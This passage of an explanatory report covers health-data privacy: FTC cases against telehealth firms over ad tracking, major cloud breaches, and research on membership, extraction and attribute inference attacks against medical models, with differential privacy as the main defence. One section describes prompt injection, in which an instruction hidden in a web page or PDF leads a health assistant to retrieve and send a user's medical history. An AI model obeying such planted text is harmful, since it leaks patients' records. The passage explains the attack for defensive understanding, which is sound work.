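2. Meta's tools sent Meta a record of the action, with the customer's email and internet addresses and a code for the treatment. "Apollo" stood for mental health and "Zeus" for erectile dysfunction. Meta's internal messages listed the conditions beside the codewords.
3. Meta matched the email address to a Facebook or Instagram account.
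4. Hims grouped the matched people into audiences for its adverts, with names such as "All Time Hims ED Purchasers".
5. Meta also looked for other users who resembled those customers, so that Hims could advertise to them.

The FTC counts about 8 million such records. It alleges that between September 2020 and June 2023, Hims also uploaded about 14 million email addresses to Meta, which matched about 10 million of them to accounts. Hims sent Snap five lists containing over a million more, and placed pixels from at least 13 other companies on its site. Until at least August 2023, Hims told visitors on its homepage that sensitive information was "only accessed by the medical providers managing your care".

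### From GoodRx to Hims & Hers

Hims is the latest company to face such claims. Nixon Peabody (2026), a law firm, cites a 2022 investigation that found 49 of 50 telehealth websites sharing data with advertisers.

In the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief*, which the Justice Department filed in 2023, the government alleged that GoodRx, a prescription discount service, had promised not to share health information with advertisers, then sent the names of users' medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others. GoodRx also allegedly uploaded lists of people who had bought particular drugs so that it could show them adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The company paid $1.5 million, admitted no wrongdoing and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising.

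BetterHelp, an online counselling service, settled with the FTC the same year for $7.8 million, to be returned to customers, also without admitting wrongdoing. According to the FTC, it had uploaded the email addresses of nearly 2 million current and former clients to Facebook. BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, turning each into a fixed string of characters that looks random. Hashing hides an address from a thief, but Facebook could hash its own users' addresses the same way and look for matches. As with the coded records discussed earlier, whether the data identified anyone depended on what the recipient already had.

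Cerebral, which offers online mental health care, told about 3.2 million people in 2023 that its tracking tools might have exposed their data. The sharing ran from October 2019 to January 2023, according to Myers and colleagues. In April 2024 the company agreed to pay over $7 million, most of it for refunds. The FTC also accused Cerebral of mailing more than 6,000 patients postcards, without envelopes, that showed their names and wording that appeared to reveal their treatment.

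The Flo case went further than the others because users took it to a jury. The FTC had settled with Flo in 2021 without a fine, requiring the company to get users' consent before sharing their health information. Users then sued Flo and the companies that received the data. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, which left Meta to face the verdict. In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated a California eavesdropping law by collecting what women entered in the app without their consent. Meta rejected the verdict and said it would consider its legal options. The jury did not set damages, which under that law can reach $5,000 for each violation. The verdict held the company that received the data liable, whereas the FTC's cases were against the companies that sent it.

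The FTC, Utah and California sued Hims & Hers on 29 July 2026 over its billing and privacy practices. The company called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). In October it asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that its privacy policy had disclosed the data sharing (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Hims defends its privacy disclosures against FTC health-data allegations*). The FTC says the company did not disclose it clearly and conspicuously. Much of the privacy dispute is therefore about whether wording in a policy can outweigh a promise on the homepage.

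Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin joined the suit against Hims & Hers on 10 November, and the number of counts rose from nine to sixteen (Rijo, 2026, *Hims & Hers faces seven states*). The FTC lists the case as pending. If the court accepts the company's argument, other health apps could defend similar sharing by citing their own policies.

### Harm shown and harm feared

The disclosures themselves are the best-documented harm. Millions of people sought help for depression, addiction or sexual problems without expecting an advertising company to find out. Some paid for a service they might have avoided had they known, which is why the FTC sought refunds. About 800,000 BetterHelp customers qualified, so the money came to less than $10 each. Cerebral's postcards could have revealed a patient's treatment to family or neighbours, and an advert for a particular drug could do the same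 on a shared screen.

The more serious fears are that employers will reject people because of a diagnosis, that insurers will refuse to cover them, or that criminals will blackmail them. Myers and colleagues list all three as possible consequences of leaks, but neither they nor Stevenson and Das followed any users to see what happened to them. The lawsuits provide little evidence either, because the FTC can win a deception case by showing that a company misled its customers about something that mattered to them, without showing that anyone lost a job or insurance. Such losses would also be hard to trace, since people whom insurers reject seldom learn which data was used.

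Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, are the most plausible route for data to get from an app to an employer or insurer. They can combine records from many sources by matching email addresses or advertising IDs. When Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, asked 37 brokers for data on Americans' mental health, 11 were willing to sell it, and some offered names and addresses. Her 2023 study shows that a market exists, but not how much of the data came from health apps or what the buyers did with it.

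## How does health data held in the cloud get stolen or exposed?

Health data can get out even when nobody means to share it, usually because an intruder breaks into a server. US hospitals, insurers and their contractors must report these breaches to HHS. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* lists 663 breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 500 people, about 242.9 million people in all. Hacking caused 81% of these breaches and accounted for more than 99% of the people affected. Another 74,299 smaller breaches, most often involving paper records, affected 340,618 people in total. These figures cover organisations bound by HIPAA, so they leave out most consumer apps.

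### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Data can be encrypted in transit (while it is moving), at rest (while it is stored) and in use (while it is being processed).

The phone and the server agree on a temporary key to encrypt data in transit, so someone on the same Wi-Fi network sees only scrambled traffic. This protection fails if an app accepts an impostor's security certificate, as 22 of the apps Stevenson and Das scanned would. Encryption at rest protects stored files if someone steals a disk or copies the files without the key. It does little against a thief who logs in as an employee, because the storage system decrypts files for any account with permission to read them.

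Encryption in use would keep data scrambled while a processor works on it, but ordinary cloud models cannot run that way. For example, a heart rhythm model might subtract a 640-millisecond gap between heartbeats from an 812-millisecond one to get 172. Standard encryption would turn each number into a block of apparently random digits, and subtracting the blocks would give a result unrelated to 172. A neural network may do millions of additions and multiplications on a recording, so the server has to decrypt it first. Protected hardware and some newer forms of encryption can reduce the resulting exposure, but they slow the computation.

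*Designing a Secure and Resilient Distributed Smartphone Participant Data Collection System* (2025) describes a working system, much like the wristband example, that collects movement, location and survey answers for a US government-funded health study. The app encrypts location before storing it, because it could reveal where a participant lives and works, and encrypts everything it sends to the cloud. The server accepts data only from phones that present a valid token, a digital pass unique to each phone. However, the project's analysts need to query the cloud database directly from their own software for their research, so anyone who stole an analyst's login could presumably query it too.

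US law encourages encryption by not requiring companies to notify anyone if a thief takes records encrypted to the federal standard. The official totals therefore leave out these thefts. A company that encrypts its disks can still appear in the totals, because an intruder with a working login receives readable records.

### Who secures what

An app maker and its cloud host divide the security work between them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest host, calls this the shared responsibility model. The details vary by contract, but the usual division looks like this:

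| Task | Who usually does it |
|---|---|
| Guarding the data centre and maintaining the hardware | Host |
| Keeping one customer's systems separate from another's | Host |
| Updating the operating system | App maker if it rents basic servers, host if it rents a managed service |
| Choosing which accounts can read which files | App maker |
| Requiring a second login step | App maker |
| Fixing flaws in the app and its connections | App maker |
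| Holding the encryption keys | Either |

A cloud host can offer a second login step or private storage settings, but the customer has to use them correctly. A breach in a company's AWS systems therefore does not mean that Amazon's defences failed.

### Stolen logins

The largest health-data breach on record was at Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims and prescriptions for much of the US health system. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told the US Senate in 2024 that criminals had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone. They got in on 12 February 2024 and nine days later launched ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays a ransom. UnitedHealth paid about $22 million.

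The breach affected an estimated 192.7 million people, according to HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*. Billing and prescriptions stopped, causing nearly $2.5 billion in financial losses, according to Rajput, Zuberi and colleagues in *Mapping Machine Learning–Driven Cybersecurity Solutions in Health Care*. A second login factor would probably have stopped a criminal who had only a password. When the HHS Office for Civil Rights investigated the breaches of 2024, it listed poor checks of users' identities among the main weaknesses it found.

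A similar theft in January 2025 reached hospital records held by Oracle Health, which supplies record software. The intruder used "stolen customer credentials" to get into old servers from Cerner, a company Oracle bought in 2022, according to an Oracle notice quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). The servers held diagnoses, medications, test results and medical images that Oracle had not yet moved to its cloud. Oracle says its cloud was not breached. Moving the records sooner might have protected them, so keeping data out of the cloud does not guarantee its safety.

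Oracle told the hospitals that they had to decide whether to notify patients. Some hospitals did not receive a list of the people affected until November 2025, ten months after the intrusion, according to HIPAA Journal's *Almost 20 Million Individuals Affected by 2025 Data Breach at Oracle Health/Cerner* (2026). AdventHealth's *Oracle Health Data Incident*, a notice from one of the hospital systems, says investigators had asked everyone involved to delay telling patients.

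A customer's weak security can also expose its supplier's data. In 2025, a thief got the credentials to a storage location at Veradigm, another records company, through an incident at one of its customers. The location held data on about 2.7 million people.

### Open storage and weak interfaces

Health data is sometimes exposed because a company leaves a database open to the internet without a password. In 2024, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found such a database belonging to Confidant Health, a US company that treats addiction and mental illness online. Its files included notes and recordings of therapy sessions. The company closed the database after Fowler reported it. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether anyone else looked inside an open database.

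Misconfigured software can also send data to the wrong place. Blue Shield of California, a health insurer, set up Google Analytics on some of its websites in a way that shared members' data with Google Ads for almost three years. It reported a breach affecting up to 4.7 million people, the number of members who had used the sites. According to HIPAA Journal, it is unclear how many of them had health information disclosed, and there is no sign that criminals got any of it. Official breach totals include both this incident and ransomware attacks in which attackers stole Social Security numbers and diagnoses.

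Health apps fetch records through an interface, which is a set of requests that one program accepts from another. A common flaw is that the server checks whether the user has logged in but not whether the requested record belongs to that user. A patient could then change a number in the request and receive someone else's record.

The security researcher Alissa Knight tested interfaces of this kind in 2021 and reported that one patient's login opened about 4 million patient and clinician records. Knight found the flaws at companies that combine records from many providers, while the record systems' own interfaces held up better. Approov, which sells protection for interfaces, sponsored the work. Because it was a test, it shows only what a thief could have taken. The connectors that bring medical records into AI assistants use the same general kind of interface.

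### One supplier, many hospitals

Suppliers were involved in 43% of US healthcare breaches in the first half of 2026 (Rosanes, *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches*, 2026). A single intrusion at a supplier can expose the patients of many hospitals. From 2 to 18 December 2025, for example, an intruder had access to part of the AWS systems of Aesto Health, which archives and transfers medical records. The breach affected at least 30 of its healthcare clients and 9.5 million people (HIPAA Journal, *Aesto Health Data Breach Affects 9.5 Million Patients*, 2026).

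These are the largest health-data breaches reported in 2025 and 2026:

| Organisation | What it does | Reported | People affected | What is known about the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduent | Back-office work for health organisations and governments | 2025 | 62.2 million | A ransomware group claimed it |
| Oracle Health (Cerner) | Hospital record systems | 2025 | Almost 20 million, unconfirmed | Stolen customer logins, old servers |
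| DentaQuest | Dental benefits | 2026 | At least 15 million | An extortion group claimed it and leaked data |
| Aflac | Insurance | 2025 | 13.9 million | Probably a known criminal group |
| Aesto Health | Record archiving and transfer | 2026 | 9.5 million | Intruder in its AWS systems |
| Episource | Medical coding | 2025 | 6.7 million | Ransomware group in its AWS systems |

As of June 2026, the federal list showed 772 large breaches reported in 2025, a record, affecting 139.7 million people. Conduent accounts for about 45% of those people.

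Early counts of the people affected are often far too low. Conduent first reported 42,616 people. In October 2026, the federal list still showed 501 for Oracle Health, a placeholder that companies use while they are still counting. If the figure of almost 20 million is right, the 2025 total is closer to 160 million. DentaQuest's count may also rise, since one researcher estimated that the leaked files cover more than 23.4 million people, according to HIPAA Journal's *DentaQuest Starts Notifying 15 Million+ Individuals About May 2026 Cyber Incident* (2026).

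Adding up the victim counts from separate breaches also counts some people more than once. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tracks leaked data, found 2.6 million email addresses in the DentaQuest files, and about 66% of the exposed records were already in its database from earlier breaches.

HIPAA Journal's *June 2026 Healthcare Data Breach Report* (2026) counts almost 34 million people affected by healthcare data breaches in the first half of 2026, before DentaQuest and Aesto Health reported their full numbers. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts 20.2 million. Part of the gap may come from how the two classify suppliers, since the Clearinghouse has a separate category for business services.

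Criminals' own figures are even less reliable. NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system, confirmed that a breach it traced to an unnamed supplier affected at least 1.8 million people. According to SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen from NYC Health* (2026), a group called LeakNet claims to hold data on more than 12 million people, but nobody has confirmed this. The stolen data includes biometric information, which patients cannot change as they would a password.

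### Attacks on the model itself

Machine learning gives attackers new targets. They might query a model to find out whose records it was trained on, copy the model by collecting its answers, or add false records to its training data. These methods have caused far less recorded loss than ordinary breaches. HIPAA Journal describes the 23 largest breaches reported in 2025 and gives causes for the 25 largest reported in June 2026, and none was an attack on a model.

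Breach records might miss attacks on models. Of the 25 breaches in June, 12 are listed only as a "network server hacking incident", two of them with confirmed data theft. Someone who extracts information by asking a model ordinary-looking questions may also leave no sign of a break-in. But a thief who reaches a database gets complete records with names, while an attack on a model usually yields fragments or a guess about who was in the training data. Criminals who want records to sell or hold for ransom therefore have little reason to attack a model, which is harder.

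For patients, the main danger a cloud model adds is often that another company holds a copy of their records. Xsolis, for example, sells AI software that helps hospitals manage patients' cases. In January 2026, an intruder gained access to its systems for four days through a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into giving up a login or opening a harmful file. The exposed files held names, Social Security numbers and treatment information for almost 1.4 million people.

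AI also helps criminals carry out ordinary attacks. A 2026 IBM study of 602 breached organisations found that AI-driven attacks rose 56% in a year and added about $1 million to the average cost of a breach, according to *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items*, a summary by the law firm Saul Ewing. Defenders can use machine learning too, for example to spot unusual network traffic. Rajput and colleagues found 45 studies of such defences in healthcare, but only one showed a system working in a real organisation. Most relied on synthetic data or outdated test sets.

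### Staff who paste records into outside AI tools

In 2026, Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, restricted access to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature, after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) describes the case and cites a study that counted 271 million queries to the tool from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. The study does not show how many of those queries contained patient information.

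The Monument case involved no theft. The risk is that data pass to a company the hospital may have no contract with, and without a contract the hospital cannot control how long the company keeps the data or what it does with them. Technical defences against intruders don't help much here, because the person copying the data is allowed to read them.

A ban also has drawbacks. Monument's chief information officer faced objections after restricting the tool, and clinicians who find it useful may use it on their own phones instead. Other hospitals have built such tools into their record systems, where they can set terms for the data and track its use. That seems better than a ban, as long as the approved tool is good enough that staff don't look for another.

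### Assistants that read records and act on them

An AI assistant with access to medical records may also read web pages and emails, and may be able to send messages or use other services. This exposes it to an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives both the user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those a stranger has planted in a document. Someone could hide an instruction in a web page or PDF for the assistant to look up the user's medical history and include it in a message.

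Encryption doesn't prevent this attack, because the assistant has permission to read the records. The attack works only if the assistant can reach private data, read text that an outsider could have written, and send information out. Developers can block it by removing any one of these abilities, though doing so makes the assistant less useful. An assistant that only explains lab results already stored in its own system is much safer than one that also books appointments and answers email.

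OpenAI describes several safeguards for the health feature in ChatGPT. By default, the assistant asks for permission before using connected records in a reply, but users can turn these prompts off by choosing "always allow". Before ChatGPT takes an action in another connected service that could disclose health information, such as sending a training plan to a running partner, additional checks compare what would be shared with what the user asked for. ChatGPT may also ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. OpenAI tests these protections with red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but its announcement doesn't give figures for how often the attacks succeed.

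Confirmation works only if users read what they are approving, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. Someone could also get into a connected assistant with a stolen password. When a user disconnects a source of records, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but details already in past conversations stay there until the user deletes those conversations, and anyone who gets into the account could read them.

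## Can a trained model reveal the patients it learned from?

A company can delete its patient records after training a model and still publish the model or sell access to it, even though the model's parameters may retain traces of those patients.

When patients resemble each other, a model can predict its training data well by learning a general pattern, such as the irregular gaps between heartbeats in atrial fibrillation. A detail that appears once, such as a surname beside a rare diagnosis, fits no pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing it, which researchers call memorisation. According to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, language models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text. They can do so even without overfitting, that is, without performing much better on training data than on new data.

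A good model may need to memorise some of its training data. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point to theoretical work suggesting that a model must fit unusual training records to do as well as possible on unusual patients later.

### Three ways to attack a model

An extraction attack makes a model repeat its training data. The attacker types an opening, such as a patient's name and the date of a visit, and reads what the model writes next. The attacker needs only the model's answers, but the attack works only on models that generate text, images or records.

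An attribute inference attack recovers a hidden fact about a person by giving a model the known facts and seeing what it predicts for the missing one. Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026), in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, did this to models that fill gaps in a series of readings, such as those left when a sensor drops out. Using only the models' outputs, they made predictions with a precision of 78% in general and 90% where a membership attack had first picked out likely training data.

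In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. The attacker usually has the record, or part of it, and needs the model's scores, such as "78% chance of pneumonia", because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on.

An attacker who has the model's parameters, or can watch them change during training, can do more. Knolle and colleagues left those attacks out because a careful company would not allow such access.

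The strongest membership attacks rely on reference models, which the attacker trains on similar data. Some of them include the target record and others don't. The attacker notes the score each one gives the record, then checks which group the real model's score resembles. Knolle and colleagues measure a record's exposure as the chance that a model trained on it scores it higher than a model that never saw it. This number is the AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect:

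AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the scores from models trained with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models trained without it, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the scores average 2 with the record and 1 without it, and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups, the AUC is about 0.92.

Knowing that a patient's record was in the training data reveals less than knowing their diagnosis, but membership inference has become the standard test because its success rate also bounds the success of other attacks, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains. An attacker who can't tell whether a record was in the training data can't extract that record from the model either.

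### What a membership hit is worth

Suppose an attack correctly flags 5% of members, the people whose data trained the model, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If the attacker tries it on 10,000 people, 100 of whom are members, it flags 5 members and 99 of the 9,900 others, so only 5 of the 104 people flagged are members. Being flagged raises the chance that someone is a member from 1% to 4.8%, so a flagged person is still very probably not a member.

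Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use the general formula:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Precision is the share of hits that are right, p is the share of candidates who were members, TPR is the share of members caught, and FPR is the share of non-members wrongly flagged. In a typical experiment half the candidates are members, so 83% of the same attack's hits would be right. Precision also depends heavily on FPR. If the attack still caught 5% of members but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members, a third of its hits would be right even if only 1 candidate in 100 were a member.

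### Tests on clinical language models

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, further trained an existing language model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System so that it could suggest diagnoses. Its first suggestion was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%. When they then prompted it with text from the records, its 10,000 replies contained 3,192 identifiers from the source notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

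The researchers deliberately left identifiers in the records. A hospital that removed them before training would leak fewer identifiers but would still leak some sensitive facts. In 200 replies that overlapped with the notes, manual reviewers found 30 identifiers that the automatic detector had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family relationships.

Stopping training early only partly prevents copying. In a second model, copying had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

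The amount copied also depended on how much of the record the researchers supplied. When they supplied 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), 2.3% of the first model's replies contained a copied run of 30 tokens, compared with 28.2% when they supplied 500. However, an attacker who has 500 tokens of someone's record already knows a good deal about that person. Some of the overlap is also not memorization, because even before the extra training, 7.2% of replies contained such a run when the researchers supplied 500 tokens.

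Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested attackers who know less. They trained an open model with 9 billion parameters on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small US family practices, all of whom had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses. They then gave the model facts about a patient and had it write a clinical note. The table shows the average AUC for using these notes to distinguish patients who had a diagnosis from those who did not. The last column compares this with matched patients whose notes were not in the training data.

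| What the attacker knows | Average AUC | Gain over patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some of the medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

When the model was given the facts in the bottom row, which could come from an appointment reminder, 95.9% of the notes it generated contained text copied from the patient's own records, drawn from 2.8 different notes on average. The model did best on abortion (0.91) and HIV (0.82). The most important evidence is in the last column. A model can guess at depression from someone's age and job, but it would guess equally well for a patient it hadn't trained on, so the gain of 0.22 must come from training on the patient's notes.

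Two details make the result less alarming. About 36% of the copied tokens were boilerplate, such as "negative for chest pain". Generated notes that disclosed an abortion were right 98% of the time, but about half of the test patients had had one. Among all patients in the training data, 7.7% had, and at that rate the same model would be right roughly 80% of the time. The researchers also used notes with names left in and a model without the later training that turns it into a chatbot. That training might reduce copying or make the model more likely to comply with requests.

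### Tests on models of coded health records

Some models learn from coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, instead of prose. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), from an MIT-led team, presents six tests for memorization in these models and applies them to EHRMamba2. That model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified hospital records, so the researchers knew which patients' records were in the training data.

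In the main test, they prompted the model with a patient's age, or with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of a record, after removing any code directly related to the sensitive condition. They counted the model as predicting a condition when it appeared in more than 30% of the futures the model generated. Age alone produced no predictions. With 50 codes, the model made 202 predictions of a mental health condition and was right 72% of the time, though it found only 11% of the patients who had one. It made 162 predictions of substance abuse (58% right) and 23 of infectious disease (41% right).

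Many of these predictions could reflect sound medical reasoning. One record showed a very low count of CD8 immune cells, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it generated. To test whether such a prediction came from memory, the team changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction disappeared. This test is weak because alcohol abuse does vary with age. Ronaghi and colleagues' comparison with unseen patients is a better test.

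In the membership test, the model's scores for training patients and other patients did not differ significantly, even when the researchers supplied 1,024 tokens of a patient's history. They also tried to infer sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent a patient, but did no better than chance.

*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records. The basic attack correctly identified 1.46% of 10,000 training examples, while wrongly flagging 1% of examples that were not in the training data. If 1 in 100 candidates were in the training data, only about 1.5% of the examples it flagged would be correct. The study used simple attacks without reference models, so a more determined attacker might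 do better.

### Tests on heart recordings and medical images

*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* covers models that turn an ECG into an embedding for other software to use. The team trained four kinds of model on each of five public datasets. With access to the embeddings, an attacker could pick out every member of two small datasets from two of the models. In the largest dataset, the attack caught between 6% and 28% of members, depending on the model, while an attacker who saw only a single score per recording caught at most 14%.

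The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. One of the two small datasets holds about 300 hours of recordings at 20 to 24 hours each, or roughly 12 to 15 people, which is too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. The paper acknowledges that the people outside the training data came from other datasets, recorded on other equipment, so the attack may have recognised the equipment or the hospital instead of the person. That would still be a leak if it showed that someone had attended a particular clinic.

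Knolle and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their tests. For each of seven datasets they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so members and non-members came from the same source. The data included 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 people and 418,007 emergency department records. On average the attacks did little better than guessing. In every dataset, however, an attacker could infer membership almost perfectly for a small group of patients.

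Some of these patients were still exposed when the attacker had only part of the record, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, or only lead I of the ECG. Lead I is the signal between the two arms, which a wristband typically records.

Larger models exposed more people. In a set of skin images, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95 with a smaller model. With larger models, the share of patients who did rose to 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000 and finally 1 in 10. The larger models also performed better at diagnosis, so a developer has a reason to choose the riskier model.

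That trade-off is not always necessary. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took an existing chest X-ray model and trained only a small final part of it on new patients. When this part was a simple linear formula, 1.4% of patients reached an AUC of 0.9, compared with 59.6% when it was a small neural network trained for 30 passes. The two versions diagnosed about equally well (0.772 and 0.766, where 1 is perfect). The existing model had already been trained on X-rays from the same collection, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the gap is large.

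### Which patients are most exposed

Patients who differ from most others in the data face the highest risk. Knolle and colleagues examined the 1% of records that were easiest to attack. In the emergency data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared among these records 126% more often than their share of the data would predict. The excess was 31% for Black patients and 18% for people with cancer. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among these records as expected. Most of the over-represented groups made up less than a fifth of their full dataset.

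Race or sex as such does not seem to be the cause. Askari and Golnari measured how strongly the X-ray models encoded each patient's age, sex and race, and found that this barely predicted whose membership in the training data leaked. Unusual records leaked regardless of which patients they came from.

The evidence on rare diseases is only suggestive. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with diagnoses that appeared only once in the data and found two worrying predictions, but in both cases the diagnosis code in the prompt, such as sedative dependence, nearly implied the prediction. They also looked separately at patients over 85, about 5% of the dataset, because a leaked fact is easier to link to a person when few others fit the description.

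A long text record adds to the risk because clinicians often copy passages from one note into the next, and models are more likely to memorise text they see repeatedly. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the revealing passages unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. For X-rays, Askari and Golnari found that most of the apparent effect of a long record comes from the scoring method. Auditors usually score each patient by the most exposed image, so a patient with twenty images has twenty chances of a high score.

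### Does the attacker learn anything new?

Jebreel and colleagues think membership inference is a weak threat. They reviewed 13 influential attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and asked whether each was reliable, computationally practical and aimed at an accurate model that did not overfit. No attack met all the conditions. Only 16 combinations were reliable, meaning that at least 95% of the records flagged as training data would be flagged correctly if 1 candidate record in 10 came from the training data.

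They also argue that the attack achieves little. If the training data cover only part of a population, a person can plausibly deny being in them, and if the data cover everyone, membership is already known. Someone who already holds a patient's ECG and diagnosis also gains little by learning that a company trained a model on those records.

This argument works well for a model trained on the general public. If the wristband maker trained its rhythm detector on all its customers, membership would show only that someone had bought a band. The argument works badly when everyone in the training data shares a medical condition. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy, where membership reveals that a person has cancer. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership can be sensitive in such cases.

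The attacker may also start with better odds than 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. A relative who knows that someone attended the clinic during the study might put the chance of membership at one half, and the attack that was right 4.8% of the time would then be right 83% of the time. Attacks can also be run with few resources. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using one ready-made reference model and no special hardware, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members in this test came from different hospitals, which probably helped the attack.

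The reply is strongest for extraction, because someone who has an appointment reminder does not know the patient's HIV status, but the model Ronaghi and colleagues trained could reveal it.

### Differential privacy

The main defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one person's record, and S any set of models that training might produce. Training is differentially private if

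Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without that person. The number ε, epsilon, sets how close "almost" is, and smaller values are stricter. The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which Knolle and colleagues set at 1 divided by the number of records.

Ordinary training takes many small steps. At each one, the software works out how the parameters should change to reduce the error on each record in a batch, and applies the average. Private training adds two operations:

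1. Clipping. The software shrinks any record's change that is longer than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and an unusual patient's record calls for a change of length 10, the software divides it by 10.
2. Noise. It adds random numbers, scaled to that limit, to the combined change.

Training can limit how far any single record changes the model's parameters and add enough noise to hide a change of that size. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of patients share, because the changes from their records add up while the noise largely cancels out.

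The formula also limits membership inference. Suppose S is the set of all models that would lead an attacker to answer "member". The probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's hit rate if the person was in the data, and its false-alarm rate if not. Ignoring δ, the hit rate can be at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate. At epsilon 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so an attack with a 1% false-alarm rate can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. At epsilon 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the limit is far above 100%. The swapped version of the formula still applies, but it only keeps the hit rate below 99.97%.

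| Epsilon | Most members an attack can catch at 1% false alarms | Most hits that can be right if 1 candidate in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 50.2% |

These upper limits hold for any attacker, however much the attacker already knows. Real attacks usually fall well short of them, so a model trained at epsilon 8 may resist every known attack even though the formula guarantees almost no protection.

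The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Knolle and colleagues found that exposure fell as epsilon shrank, but some patients still exceeded the cap at epsilon 1. The guarantee covered single records, and these patients had supplied several. In the simplest accounting, a person with ten records, each protected at epsilon 1, has a guarantee of only epsilon 10. A wristband wearer may supply thousands of recordings, so the maker would have to clip and count by person rather than by recording.

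Differential privacy does not stop a model from inferring things about people whose data it never saw. A private model could still estimate a new patient's age or detect atrial fibrillation from their ECG, because it learned patterns shared across the patients in its training data.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Clipping reduces the largest changes, which often come from unusual patients, and noise obscures small groups first. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting unfairness to a minority group. The bound is proportional to 1/(ε√(np)), where n is the number of people in the data and p is the group's share of them. It is ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the data as for one that makes up all of it, and halving ε doubles the bound.

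The measured loss of accuracy varies with the method. The same paper reproduces results on US census data at a very strict epsilon of 0.1, where a neural network's accuracy fell from 84.14% to 84.03%. The accuracy of logistic regression, a simpler method, fell from 83.80% to 62.63%, with wide variation between runs.

Knolle and colleagues are optimistic that medical models can have strong privacy guarantees with very little loss of accuracy, and cite four studies as evidence, one of them on medical imaging. They tuned their private models only once, at the loose setting of epsilon 100, and say that tuning at each privacy level would probably have improved diagnosis. Jebreel and colleagues are more cautious, since even a 1% loss of accuracy could have serious consequences when a model diagnoses rare diseases.

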